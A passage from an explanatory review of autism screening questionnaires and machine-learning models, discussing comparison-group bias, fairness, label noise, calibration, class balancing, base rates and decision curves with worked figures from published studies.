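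Non-autistic people whom the models flagged as autistic had more behavioural problems and were more likely to have attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Clinics see many people with ADHD, so these false alarms would be common there. The autistic people whom the models missed tended to have fewer behavioural problems. Those the community model missed also had higher IQs and more aggressive behaviour, but fewer social and attention problems.

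*Multi-modular AI Approach to Streamline Autism Diagnosis in Young Children* describes models trained on score sheets from clinics but intended for a very different setting. The developers expected accuracy to fall too far with standard methods, so they added random noise to the training data, among other measures.

### Why the comparison group matters

A screening tool looks more accurate when autistic people are compared with people nobody suspects of being autistic, like most of Allison and colleagues' controls, than with people who have similar difficulties. This effect is called spectrum bias. Sollis and colleagues' Polish test has this weakness because every child without a diagnosis was developing typically.

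For *Validation of the Quantitative Checklist for Autism in Toddlers* (2019), Ruta, Chiarotti and colleagues gave the 25-item Q-CHAT to the parents of 139 autistic children, 126 typically developing children and 50 children with developmental delay but no autism, all in Italy.

| Q-CHAT cut-off | Autistic children flagged | Typical children cleared | Delayed children cleared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
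| 27 | 83% | 78% | 44% |
| 31 | 73% | 92% | 76% |
| 39 | 55% | 99% | 94% |

A cut-off of 27 best separated autistic from typical children, but it also flagged 28 of the 50 children with developmental delay. Raising the cut-off to 31 meant that most of those 28 were no longer flagged, but more autistic children were missed. The children with developmental delay scored 27 on average and the typical children 21. This gap disappeared when Ruta and colleagues adjusted for age and developmental level, which a fixed cut-off does not do.

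Tartarisco, Cicceri and colleagues (2021), in *Use of Machine Learning to Investigate the Quantitative Checklist for Autism*, trained models on the same Italian data, with clinical diagnoses as the labels. Their best model used all 25 questions and reached 95% accuracy, with 90% sensitivity and 100% specificity. They present this as an improvement on the simple cut-off's 83% and 78%. But they left out the children with developmental delay, so the result does not show whether the model would correctly classify those children as not autistic. The detailed figures also come from a test set of only 52 children, about 25 of them typically developing. Correctly classifying all 25 is compatible with a true specificity as low as 87%.

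The paper's results for the ten Q-CHAT-10 questions contain an error. It gives an accuracy of 87%, a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 86%, but accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it can't be higher than both. The error may come partly from the paper's formula for specificity, which is the formula for positive predictive value.

### Adults whom doctors already suspect are autistic

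The hardest comparison is in a diagnostic clinic, where everyone has arrived because someone suspects autism. Ashwood and colleagues had both an AQ-10 score and a diagnostic decision for 425 adults at the Maudsley clinic. These are the counts behind their results table:

| AQ-10 score | Autism diagnosis | No autism diagnosis | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 or more | 244 | 79 | 323 |
| 5 or less | 71 | 31 | 102 |
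| Total | 315 | 110 | 425 |

Sensitivity was 0.77 and specificity only 0.28. Of these adults, 74% received a diagnosis, including 76% of those who scored 6 or more and 70% of those who scored lower, so the score barely changed the odds of a diagnosis. The AUC was 0.55, not significantly different from chance. The paper's abstract gives the share of low scorers who were not autistic as 36%, but the 30% in the results table matches the counts.

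If the clinic had turned away the 102 low scorers, it would have saved about £235,000 over nearly four years, and 71 autistic people would have gone without a diagnosis. The 50-item AQ did no better, with an AUC of 0.56. A version of the AQ-10 completed by a relative or close friend also did no better, so people's lack of insight into their own behaviour is unlikely to be the main problem.

Anxiety may be part of the explanation. Ashwood and colleagues tested whether the autism diagnosis and six other psychiatric conditions predicted AQ-10 scores. Only generalised anxiety disorder predicted a higher score; the autism diagnosis did not. They point out that people have to judge their own social abilities for several items, such as working out others' intentions, and that anxious people often judge themselves harshly. The disorder was also more common among non-autistic people who scored above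 the cut-off (21%) than among those below it (4%), but this comparison is fragile because the 4% is one person out of 27.

The AQ-10 may still help family doctors decide whom to refer, even if it adds little after the referral. By the time someone reaches a national clinic, a doctor has usually noticed autistic traits, and the non-autistic patients scored 6.9 on average, close to the 7.3 of the autistic patients. More than half of these patients came from other specialist services, and Ashwood and colleagues acknowledge that the AQ might do better in smaller local clinics.

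### What other clinics found

Brugha, Tyrer and colleagues (2020), in *Testing adults by questionnaire for social and communication disorders*, studied patients in general mental health services, most of whom had not been referred for autism. Of the 457 people who completed the 50-item AQ, the analysis included 92 who also had an ADOS observation. The researchers chose high scorers more often. The AQ had an AUC of 0.77, much higher than at the Maudsley. The sensitivity and specificity in the table below are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same people.

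| People compared with autistic adults | Form | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Volunteers without a diagnosis (Allison and colleagues) | AQ-10 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Mental health patients (Brugha and colleagues) | AQ-50 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Adults with suspected autism (Ashwood and colleagues) | AQ-10 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.28 |

Specificity falls steadily as the comparison group becomes more like the autistic group. The middle row uses a different version of the form, but this matters little because the two versions performed almost identically at the Maudsley.

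Robinson, Allison and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the role of three screening measures to support clinical decision-making*, also found low specificity at another British autism service. Among 422 adults, the 50-item AQ had a specificity of 0.28 and a sensitivity of 0.90. They also tested a questionnaire about empathy and one in which a relative described the person's childhood. The relative's questionnaire had the best balance of the three, with a sensitivity of 0.71 and a specificity of 0.78, which makes sense because a diagnosis requires signs from early childhood.

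Of the 236 people who met all three cut-offs, 232 (98%) were diagnosed with autism, but so were 89% of everyone assessed. The clinicians could also see the scores, and a spreadsheet copied the items a person had endorsed on the AQ and the empathy questionnaire into the diagnostic interview. Some of the agreement between the questionnaires and the diagnoses is therefore a result of how the assessments were done. Of the 15 people who met none of the cut-offs, 9 were still diagnosed.

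In *Data-Driven Decision Support for Adult Autism Diagnosis Using Machine Learning*, Batsakis, Adamou and colleagues (2022) trained models on the real diagnostic outcomes of 192 adults referred to a service in Yorkshire, of whom 28 received a diagnosis. The inputs were total scores from the same kinds of questionnaires, plus four scores that partly reflected a clinician's judgement. Most of the models had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.87, but one labelled everyone non-autistic.

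At a threshold of 1%, the best interpretable model flagged 26 of the 28 autistic adults and ruled out 86 of the 164 others. The clinic's own screening had sent 125 people for a full assessment, including 26 of the 28 autistic adults, and ruled out 65 of the others. The model would therefore have sent 21 fewer people for assessment without missing more autistic adults.

That comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers chose the threshold after seeing the outcomes, and 65 of the 67 people who never had a full assessment are labelled non-autistic in the data. If staff used the questionnaires to help decide whom to assess, the labels depend on the model's inputs. This is called verification bias, and it resembles a mild form of label leakage.

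The weights in their logistic regression model are consistent with the other clinics' results. With the other inputs held constant, a higher AQ score slightly lowered the predicted chance of autism, while a higher score on the relative's questionnaire raised it.

Other specialist services report better results for the AQ-10. *Prevalence and Clinical Correlates of Autistic Traits Across Eating Disorder Diagnoses* cites an outpatient eating-disorder service in which 80% of patients with an autism diagnosis scored above the threshold, compared with 6.5% of non-autistic patients. In another eating-disorder sample, the AQ-10 had an accuracy of 85% but a sensitivity of only 69%. Both results come from comparing people who already had an autism diagnosis with people who did not, a design closer to Allison and colleagues' than to Ashwood and colleagues'.

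### How rare prospective tests are

Most of these studies looked back at existing records. In a prospective study, researchers enrol people before anyone knows who is autistic, use the tool in its intended setting, and then assess them for autism. This avoids choosing a comparison group that is easy to tell apart from autistic people, and it shows how many people fail to complete the test.

In *Artificial-intelligence–based developmental screening for pre-school children (ages 3–6)*, Arslan and Gül (2026) found 16 studies of AI screening tools for children up to six years old. Their search excluded papers that only tested methods on ready-labelled datasets, which would rule out most work on the app data. Even so, they describe only one tool, the tablet app SenseToKnow, as tested prospectively in routine check-ups. It had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 81% among 475 toddlers. The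 three studies of questionnaire models reported only internal cross-validation.

The eye-tracking device EarliPoint was the only tool credited with an independent replication group. Its sensitivity fell only from 82% to 81%, but its specificity fell from 90% to 82%.

The best results in the review, a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 95.5%, came from 95 children at a single centre. A model that used the health records of 780,610 young children had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 81%. The tools and settings differ too much to rank the results, and Arslan and Gül did not formally grade the studies' quality. However, they expect the highest figures to be the least likely to be reproduced in the community.

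### Sex, ethnicity, language and culture

A tool can have good overall accuracy and still work badly for one group. Of the 16 tools in Arslan and Gül's review, only SenseToKnow was reported to have stable accuracy across sex, race and ethnicity.

Several AQ-10 items seem to work differently for men and women. *Protocol for a systematic review evaluating psychometric properties and gender-related measurement (non)invariance* describes an analysis of 7,076 people from the general population that found gender bias in eight of the ten items. Men were more likely to endorse four of these items, and women the other four. Two smaller studies had found bias in only one or two items, and *Gender bias in autism screening* notes that neither study found bias in the total score. In the first of these studies, the biases in two items had cancelled each other out.

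Opposite biases in different items can cancel out when every item is worth one point, but they may no longer cancel in a machine-learning model that keeps only five items or gives some more weight than others. The developer would need to check the new version separately for men and women, even if the original form had passed that check.

Among the adults Robinson and colleagues studied, men and women were about equally likely to receive a diagnosis (89% and 90%), and the autistic women had slightly higher AQ scores than the autistic men. This is reassuring about women who reach a clinic, but the study doesn't cover women who are never referred. In Brugha and colleagues' sample, 11 of the 19 people who met the ADOS threshold for autism were women, and only one of the 19 had an earlier autism diagnosis. Five of the 19, all women, had a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder. If a developer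 took labels from existing medical records, nearly all of these people would be labelled non-autistic, and a model that flagged them would be scored as wrong.

Differences in sex and age between the groups can also make a model look better than it is. In Ruta and colleagues' study, 83% of the autistic children were boys, compared with 47% of the typical children, so a model could gain accuracy just by using the child's sex. *Finding the forest in the trees*, which predicted adults' autism diagnoses from online tests of thinking and perception, reports a maximum accuracy of 82%, which fell to 74% when the researchers matched the groups for age and gender.

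Culture and language may also affect the answers. Sollis and colleagues point out that expectations about eye contact, pretend play and gestures differ between societies, so parents may judge the same behaviour differently. The mother's education may matter too. In Ruta and colleagues' analysis, which adjusted for diagnosis, age and developmental level, children whose mothers had a university degree scored about six points lower on the Q-CHAT than children whose mothers had the least education. That difference is larger than the gap between the cut-offs of 27 and 31.

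A cut-off from one country can also fail in another. The British cut-off of 39 would have missed 45% of the autistic children in the Italian study by Ruta and colleagues. This may be due to how the two studies found autistic children, rather than to translation or culture. Ruta and colleagues diagnosed the children in clinics, whereas the British researchers recruited mainly through a website, which may have attracted parents of children with more marked difficulties.

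Researchers can't answer most of these questions with the public data. The Polish file has the child's sex and the mother's education but not ethnicity, and all the families lived in one country. The UCI adult file includes ethnicity, but its labels come from the questionnaire score. A model that has relearned the scoring rule will be equally accurate for every ethnic group because it makes the same calculation for everyone. If parents in one community tend to under-report a behaviour, the label and the prediction will both be too low, and a fairness test will still show perfect agreement.

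Even with clinical diagnoses, small groups limit what a study can detect. Ruta and colleagues' study included 23 autistic girls. If a test caught 19 of them, its sensitivity would be 83%, with a 95% interval from 63% to 93%. A study of that size could fail to show that a tool works much worse for girls than for boys. Sometimes researchers lack the information altogether. Robinson and colleagues had no data on ethnicity because their service did not routinely record it at the time.

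### When the diagnosis itself is uncertain

All these tests treat the clinical diagnosis as correct, but clinicians can be wrong and their methods differ. The Maudsley clinic diagnosed autism in 73% of its adults, the service in Robinson and colleagues' study in 89%, and the Yorkshire service in 15%. Referral patterns may explain much of this variation, but clinicians may also use different thresholds for diagnosis. The first two services used different diagnostic manuals, and both manuals have since changed.

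Brugha and colleagues relied on the ADOS alone, without a developmental history or a team discussion. They found 19 cases with a threshold of 10 points and 25 with a threshold of 7. The same patient, with the same questionnaire answers, can therefore count as a missed case at one threshold but not at the other.

Age adds to the uncertainty for toddlers. *Diagnostic shifts in autism spectrum disorder* examines younger siblings of autistic children at 24 and 36 months. Its premise is that autism has a blurred boundary, so a child near it may appear to gain or lose the diagnosis between assessments. The Polish toddlers were about 21 months old, and some of the models' apparent errors might not count as errors if the children were diagnosed again a year later.

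Random mistakes in diagnosis make a tool look less accurate than it is. *Integrating Multimodal Neuroimaging and Physical-Health Markers for Autism Spectrum Disorder* cites this in defence of its modest results. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people are autistic, and that clinicians recognise 90% of them and correctly rule out autism in 95% of the others. They diagnose 475 people, 450 correctly and 25 wrongly. A perfect tool would agree with 450 of those 475 diagnoses and with 475 of the 525 decisions not to diagnose, so its sensitivity would appear to be about 95% and its specificity about 90%.

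More generally, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, known as Youden's J, shrinks by a predictable factor:

apparent J = true J × (a + b − 1).

Here a is the share of diagnosed people who really are autistic, and b is the share of undiagnosed people who really are not. The formula assumes that the clinicians' mistakes are unrelated to the tool's.

Random diagnostic mistakes can't explain the AQ-10's poor result at the Maudsley. Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.79 in Allison and colleagues' volunteers and 0.05 in the clinic. Let a be the share of people diagnosed with autism who have it, and b the share of people not diagnosed who don't. For diagnostic mistakes alone to cause that drop, a + b − 1 would have to be about 0.06, which would make the clinic's diagnoses almost worthless.

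Mistakes shared by the questionnaire and the diagnosis have the opposite effect and make a tool look more accurate than it is. At the Maudsley, AQ scores from a relative or friend correlated with the ADI-R interview (r = 0.37 for the 50-item form) but hardly at all with the ADOS observation (r = 0.04). Ashwood and colleagues suggest this is because the same person answered both the questionnaire and the interview. If that person misremembers the patient's childhood, both results will be wrong in the same direction. A validation study of a parent questionnaire is therefore more convincing if the diagnosis also draws on direct observation by someone who has not seen the score.

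## Calibration and the meaning of a positive result

A parent cannot work out from sensitivity, specificity or AUC alone how likely it is that a child with a positive result is autistic, because that also depends on how common autism is among the people tested. Some tools report a probability, such as 80%, and others report only "positive" or "negative". With either kind, an estimate that is right in one group can be badly wrong in another.

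### How researchers measure calibration

A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. If it gives a group of children a 20% chance of autism, about 20% of them should be autistic. Suppose a model gives each of 100 children one of three probabilities, and clinicians then assess them all.

| Predicted probability | Children | Autistic | Observed share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
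| 10% | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| 40% | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| 80% | 20 | 12 | 60% |

The model ranks the groups correctly, but all its probabilities are too high. A reliability diagram shows this by plotting the observed share against the predicted probability. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and this model's three points all lie below it.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between prediction and observation, weighted by the number of people in each group:

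ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |observed shareₘ − predicted probabilityₘ|.

In the example it is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.13. When a model gives many different probabilities, researchers first sort them into bins, often ten of equal width.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each prediction p and the outcome y, which is 1 for an autistic child and 0 otherwise:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)².

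A lower Brier score is better. The example scores 0.137. Predicting the overall rate of 20% for every child would score 0.160, and predicting each group's observed share would score 0.115. The score is also lower when a model separates the groups well, so a low score does not prove good calibration.

Two further measures, which van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, define in full, show the direction of the error. Both use the log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The calibration intercept is the value of a that best fits

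logit(observed probability) = a + logit(p).

A negative intercept means the predictions are too high on average. In the example, a prediction of 10% has odds of 1/9, while the observed share of 4% has odds of 1/24, which is 3/8 as large. The ratio is also 3/8 in the other two groups, so the intercept is ln(3/8), or −0.98.

The calibration slope is the coefficient of logit(p) in a logistic regression of the outcome on logit(p), with the intercept also fitted. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, a common sign of overfitting. Here the slope is exactly 1, and multiplying all the predicted odds by 3/8 would correct every probability. The AUC would stay the same because the children's ranking would not change.

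### Correct classifications with poor probabilities

Singh and colleagues found a large gap between accuracy and calibration in *ASD-Bench*. On adults, AdaBoost had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 but a calibration error of 0.302.

Singh and colleagues' version of the expected calibration error (ECE) compares a model's accuracy with its confidence, the probability it gives to the answer it chooses. AdaBoost classified every adult correctly, so its accuracy was 100% in every bin and its error was 1 minus its average confidence, which was only about 70%. AdaBoost was therefore underconfident, but Singh and colleagues blame "confidence amplification" by this type of method, which would make a model overconfident. A clinic that acted only on probabilities above 80% could miss adults whom the model classified correctly at the usual threshold of 50%. Singh and colleagues would require recalibration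 before any clinical use.

At the other extreme, their tuned TabTransformer, a neural network for tables of data, had a calibration error of 0.0000002 on adults. An error that small is appropriate when the label is computed from the answers, but the model's outputs, which are very close to 0% or 100%, would be far too extreme as probabilities of autism. At the Maudsley clinic, 76% of the adults who scored 6 or more on the AQ-10 received an autism diagnosis, but so did 70% of those who scored lower. A model that gave the first group 100% and the second 0% would have a calibration error of 0.35 there, worse than AdaBoost's 0.302.

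Singh and colleagues also conclude that calibration is weaker for adolescents than for children. Among models without a very large error in any age group, the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.067 for adolescents and 0.018 for children. But the adolescent test set had only about 164 people, compared with about 503 for children, and chance raises the ECE more in smaller samples. With ten equal bins, even a perfectly calibrated model could be expected to show an ECE of about 0.05 for adolescents and 0.03 for children.

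### Well calibrated to the wrong outcome

Ben Ammar and Karamti checked the calibration of an XGBoost model that received only personal details and found a calibration error of 0.021. They then tried two standard corrections. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the model's outputs, raised the error to 0.033. Isotonic regression, which fits a series of rising steps, lowered it from 0.021 to 0.016. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

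The probabilities were reliable but not very informative. The model's Brier score was 0.186, while predicting 36%, the overall share of positive labels, for everyone would score about 0.229.

When this model gives people a 30% probability, about 30% of them have a positive label. But the label records a questionnaire result, so the 30% is the chance of a positive screen, not of autism.

A toddler's chance of a positive result can be much higher than their chance of being autistic. Suppose a toddler from the general population has a 30% chance of a positive Q-CHAT-10, 1 toddler in 31 is autistic, and the questionnaire is as accurate as in the 2012 study that introduced it. About 22% of toddlers with a positive result would then be autistic, and about 0.3% of those with a negative result. If the toddler's personal details give no further information about autism once the result is known, this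 toddler's chance of being autistic is 0.30 × 22% + 0.70 × 0.3%, or about 7%.

A reliability diagram drawn with the same labels cannot reveal this problem, and recalibrating to those labels cannot fix it.

### The same tool where autism is rarer

A tool tested against diagnoses can still mislead if autism is less common where people use it than in the test sample. Sollis and colleagues tested the Saudi-trained model on the Polish toddlers, 54% of whom were autistic. At the lower threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 80%.

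If π is the share of people who are autistic, the positive predictive value (PPV) is

PPV = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)].

The table applies the model's sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 toddlers in three settings.

| Share autistic | Autistic toddlers flagged | Others flagged | PPV | Autistic among those cleared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 54% (Polish data) | 454 | 92 | 83% | 19% |
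| 1 in 31 | 27 | 194 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 198 | 4% | 0.2% |

A parent in the second setting who heard that the tool was "83% accurate when positive" would be badly misled. The meaning of a negative result also changes. In the Polish data, nearly a fifth of the toddlers the model classified as not autistic were autistic.

The same calculation is simpler with odds. A positive result multiplies the odds of autism by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), here 0.84/0.20 = 4.2. At a prevalence of 1 in 31, the odds start at 1 to 30 and rise to 4.2 to 30, or 0.14, which is a probability of 12%. The likelihood ratio would have to be 30 for a positive result to make autism as likely as not, and at the same sensitivity that would require a specificity of 97.2%.

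### Correcting a probability for a new base rate

A model that gives probabilities has the base rate of its training data built into them. If only the base rate changes, the correction is

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / training base odds).

In the app's toddler file, 69% of records are positive, so the odds of a positive record are 0.69/0.31 = 2.23. A prediction of 80% has odds of 4. In a population where 1 toddler in 31 is positive, the base odds are 1/30, so the adjusted odds for that prediction are 4 × (1/30) / 2.23 = 0.06, a probability of about 6%. A prediction of 50% becomes 1.5%, and one of 99% becomes 60%.

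The correction assumes that only the proportion of autistic toddlers differs between the two settings. Parents of autistic toddlers must answer the questionnaire in the same way in both settings, and so must parents of toddlers who are not autistic.

The app data break this assumption because 69% is the share with a positive score, not the share who are autistic. Replacing 69% with the prevalence of autism therefore changes the outcome being predicted as well as the base rate. The fall from 80% to 6% shows how much a base rate matters, but 6% is not a usable estimate for any particular child. The formula also has little effect on a model that has relearned the scoring rule. If such a model gives a toddler a probability of 99.99%, the corrected figure is still 99.3%.

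The assumption can fail even when the labels are diagnoses. Toddlers who already have a diagnosis may show clearer signs than toddlers whose autism nobody has noticed yet, and toddlers with worried parents tend to score higher even if they are not autistic. When Sturner and colleagues tested the Q-CHAT-10 on 18-month-olds from ordinary paediatric practices, sensitivity was 34% and specificity was 95%, compared with 91% and 89% in the original study.

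| Accuracy taken from | Chance of autism after a positive result | Chance after a negative result |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original study | 22% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary practices | 18% | 2.3% |

Both rows assume that 1 toddler in 31 is autistic, a chance of 3.2% before the test. The original figures would have given nearly the right probability of autism after a positive result, but far too low a probability after a negative one. Even 34% is probably too high for all the toddlers screened, because Sturner and colleagues recruited children with positive results much more heavily than the rest.

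A developer who suspects such differences needs a sample of people from the new setting who have had a full assessment. If the calibration slope is still close to 1 in that sample, re-estimating the intercept may be enough. Otherwise the model needs more extensive changes.

### How balancing the classes distorts probabilities

Some developers introduce a base-rate error by balancing the classes in the training data, which makes the model learn a base rate of 50%. Splitting the data before balancing avoids leaking the test set but doesn't prevent this error.

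If the true share of positives is π, balancing the classes multiplies the predicted odds by about (1 − π)/π. In Singh and colleagues' adult data, where 26% are positive, the factor is 2.8, and someone with a 20% chance of a positive label would get a prediction of 42%. Where 1 toddler in 31 is autistic, the factor is 30, and a 10% chance becomes 77%. In the app's toddler file, positives are the larger class, so balancing would lower the predicted probability of a positive label.

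Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the effect in simulations with logistic regression. They balanced the data by discarding records from the larger class, duplicating records from the smaller one, or creating artificial records with SMOTE. The factor above implies calibration intercepts of about −0.8, −2.2 and −4.6 when 30%, 10% and 1% of people are positive. In the simulations, the median intercepts after balancing were at or below −0.7, −2.1 and −4.5, while models trained on the original data had median intercepts close to 0. Balancing did not improve the AUC.

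They also built models to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, using data in which about 20% of the women had malignant tumours. At a threshold of 50%, the models trained on the original data had a sensitivity of about 30% and a specificity of 96%. Balancing the data brought both measures to around 70–80%. Lowering the original models' threshold to 19% did the same without changing their predicted probabilities.

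The same thing happens with real patient data. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained clinical models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients. AUC typically fell by 0.01 or less, while Brier scores rose by 0.029 to 0.080. In one dataset, 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, so the expected intercept after balancing was −3.2. XGBoost's intercept was −3.3 after duplicating records and −3.4 after discarding them, but only −1.8 after SMOTE.

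That difference matters when a developer tries to correct the predictions afterwards. If the developer duplicated or discarded records at random, dividing the predicted odds by (1 − π)/π should roughly restore them. In the diabetes example, the same division would overcorrect after SMOTE. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) explains that the correction does not carry over because SMOTE changes the pattern of inputs within the smaller class as well as its size.

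A more general fix is to recalibrate on data with the original mix of classes. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues re-estimated only the intercept, which brought the median intercept back to between −0.07 and 0.03 in nearly every scenario. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* reports that Platt scaling or isotonic regression removed the damage in models built from many trees. But *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the method, describes simulations in which recalibration did not always fix machine-learning models.

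In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, SMOTE raised the calibration error by only 0.009 on average, and the improvement in separating the classes usually outweighed that increase. Andersen and colleagues found no such improvement in clinical data. For a screening tool that shows people a probability, training on the original data and choosing a suitable threshold is simpler and safer than using SMOTE.

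### What a threshold implies about costs

A suitable threshold depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. If a child has probability t of being autistic, flagging the child has a 1 − t chance of being a false alarm, and clearing the child has a t chance of missing a case. If one missed case is as bad as R false alarms, the two expected costs are equal when

t = 1 / (1 + R).

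Using a probability threshold of 50% means counting a false alarm as equally bad as a missed autistic child. Lowering it to 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each autistic child found.

For R of 1, 2 and 5, Ben Ammar and Karamti found that thresholds of 0.48, 0.34 and 0.14 minimized the weighted errors of their XGBoost model. These are close to the 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 that the formula gives, as we would expect from a model that is well calibrated to its own labels. At the 0.14 threshold, the model caught 99.8% of the positive labels but flagged about 86% of everyone.

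If the predicted probabilities are wrong, a threshold won't give the intended trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. With the threshold of 0.3 that Sollis and colleagues tried, one missed case appears to count as much as 2.3 false alarms. Suppose a developer used that threshold with a model trained on the app's toddlers, in a population where 1 in 31 is autistic. Even if the training labels had recorded autism, a prediction of 30% would correspond to a real chance of about 0.6%. A clinic using the model would be accepting about 155 false alarms to avoid one missed case, probably without knowing it.

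Researchers often choose the cut-off with the highest Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which lets them avoid stating how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Sturner and colleagues did this for a version of the Q-CHAT-10 that adds up the full graded answers instead of converting each to 0 or 1. Their cut-off of 12 gave a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 79%. J gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a point of specificity, but where 1 toddler in 31 is autistic, a point of specificity affects 30 times as many children. Maximising J then treats one missed case as being as bad as 30 false alarms, which may be reasonable but should be a deliberate choice.

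How much harm a false alarm does also depends on what the follow-up assessment finds. Kurmashev and Karaieva (2026), in *Failure points in the early autism identification pathway*, cite research on children who had failed at least one autism screen. Only 18% later received an autism diagnosis, but 59% received a diagnosis of another neurodevelopmental condition. For those children, a referral could have been useful even though they were not autistic.

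### Testing usefulness with decision curves

Decision-curve analysis uses these costs to test whether a tool is better than having no tool at all. For N people and a threshold t, the net benefit is

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t/(1 − t).

The calculation gives one point for each autistic person found and subtracts a fraction of a point for each false alarm. A decision curve plots the result over a range of thresholds and compares it with flagging everyone and with flagging no one, which always scores 0.

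In a group of 3,100 toddlers, 100 of whom are autistic, a tool with the 84% sensitivity and 80% specificity used above would flag 84 toddlers who are autistic and 600 who are not.

| False alarms accepted per case found | Threshold | The tool | Flag everyone | Flag no one |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 | 10% | +17 | −233 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | −66 | −650 | 0 |

If a service accepts nine false alarms for each case found, using the tool on 3,100 toddlers is as useful as finding 17 autistic toddlers with no false alarms. If the service accepts only four false alarms per case, using the tool is worse than flagging no one.

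A tool that gives only a positive or negative result beats flagging no one only if the threshold is below the PPV, here 12%. It beats flagging everyone only if the threshold is above the chance of autism after a negative result, here 0.7%. The tool is therefore useful here at thresholds between 0.7% and 12%. In the Polish data, the same tool would be useful between 19% and 83%, so the two ranges do not overlap.

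Decision curves can also show poor calibration, which the AUC does not measure. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' ovarian tumour data, the models trained on balanced classes had almost the same AUC as the others, but their net benefit was negative at thresholds of 30% or more, so flagging no one would have been better.

The sample for a decision curve needs clinical diagnoses and a realistic share of autistic people, and the app data have neither.

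### What happens in routine screening

Large studies of the M-CHAT toddler questionnaire let us check the arithmetic. In *Accuracy of Autism Screening in a Large Pediatric Network*, Guthrie, Wallis and colleagues (2019) studied nearly universal screening at check-ups among the 25,999 toddlers in the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's network. They followed the children, including those with negative results, until they were 4 to 8 years old.

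A summary from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) gives a sensitivity of 38.8%, a specificity of 94.9% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 14.6%. These figures imply that about 2.2% of the children were autistic. At that rate, 220 of every 10,000 toddlers would be autistic. The questionnaire would flag 85 of them and 499 of the 9,780 who were not autistic, so 85 of the 584 flagged toddlers, or 14.6%, would be autistic.

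The summary also reports that 98.6% of the children with a negative result were not autistic. Among all the children, 97.8% were not autistic, so a negative result lowered the chance of autism only from 2.2% to 1.4%.

Other studies show how the base rate and the accuracy of the tool combine. The last column below is calculated from the other three.

| Tool and setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | Share autistic |
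|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| M-CHAT with follow-up interview, Philadelphia network | 38.8% | 94.9% | 14.6% | 2.2% |
| M-CHAT, 20 clinics in another health system | 33.1% | 97.8% | 17.8% | 1.4% |
| M-CHAT, children at high risk from birth | 62.4% | 91.2% | 31.4% | 6.1% |
| SACS-R, Australian community | 61.5% | 99.6% | 82.6% | 3.0% |

The results from the 20 clinics and from Australia come from Kurmashev and Karaieva's review, except for the clinics' specificity, which comes from *Early Prediction of Autistic Spectrum Disorder Using Developmental Surveillance Data*. The high-risk group, from *Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers in a Neonatal High-Risk Population*, included children born extremely early. A positive result multiplied the odds of autism by about 7 in that group and by about 7.6 in Philadelphia. The positive predictive value (PPV) was twice as high in the high-risk group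 as in Philadelphia, mainly because autism was nearly three times as common in the high-risk group.

Base rates can also differ between boys and girls in the same study, which affects the PPV. In the high-risk group, the PPV was 36% for boys and 20% for girls, although a positive result multiplied the odds of autism by about 9 for girls and 6 for boys. Fewer girls had an autism diagnosis, so a larger share of their positive results were false alarms. In Philadelphia, the PPV for girls was 7.7%. If clinicians miss more autistic girls than boys, some of the girls' apparent false alarms were correct.

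Tools with similar PPVs can differ greatly in how many autistic children they find and how many children they flag. *Early Prediction of Autistic Spectrum Disorder Using Developmental Surveillance Data* cites a study of 54,463 children in which the M-CHAT had a sensitivity of 31.2% and a specificity of 92.5%. If 1 in 31 children were autistic, its PPV would be 12%, the same as for the four-question model with a sensitivity of 84%. The four-question model would find far more of the autistic children, but it would flag 22% of all toddlers, compared with about 8% for the M-CHAT.

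The Australian result shows that PPV need not be low when autism is uncommon. SACS-R, a programme of repeated developmental checks between 12 and 24 months of age, has a specificity of 99.6%, so it wrongly flags only 4 in every 1,000 children who are not autistic, compared with 51 in Philadelphia. Kurmashev and Karaieva also cite a 2026 review of six studies and 12,633 children, which found that the current version of the M-CHAT had a persistently low PPV.

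A follow-up interview can raise the PPV. *Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder in Toddlers* describes routine screening of 11,190 toddlers, in which the current M-CHAT flagged 459. Only 33 of them (7%) turned out to be autistic. The interview cut the flagged group to 105, including all 33, which raised the PPV to 31%. Sturner and colleagues found that an interview at 18 months raised the PPV only from 28% to 36% and lowered sensitivity from 73% to 36%. They also assessed children with negative results, so they could see how many autistic children the interview had wrongly cleared.

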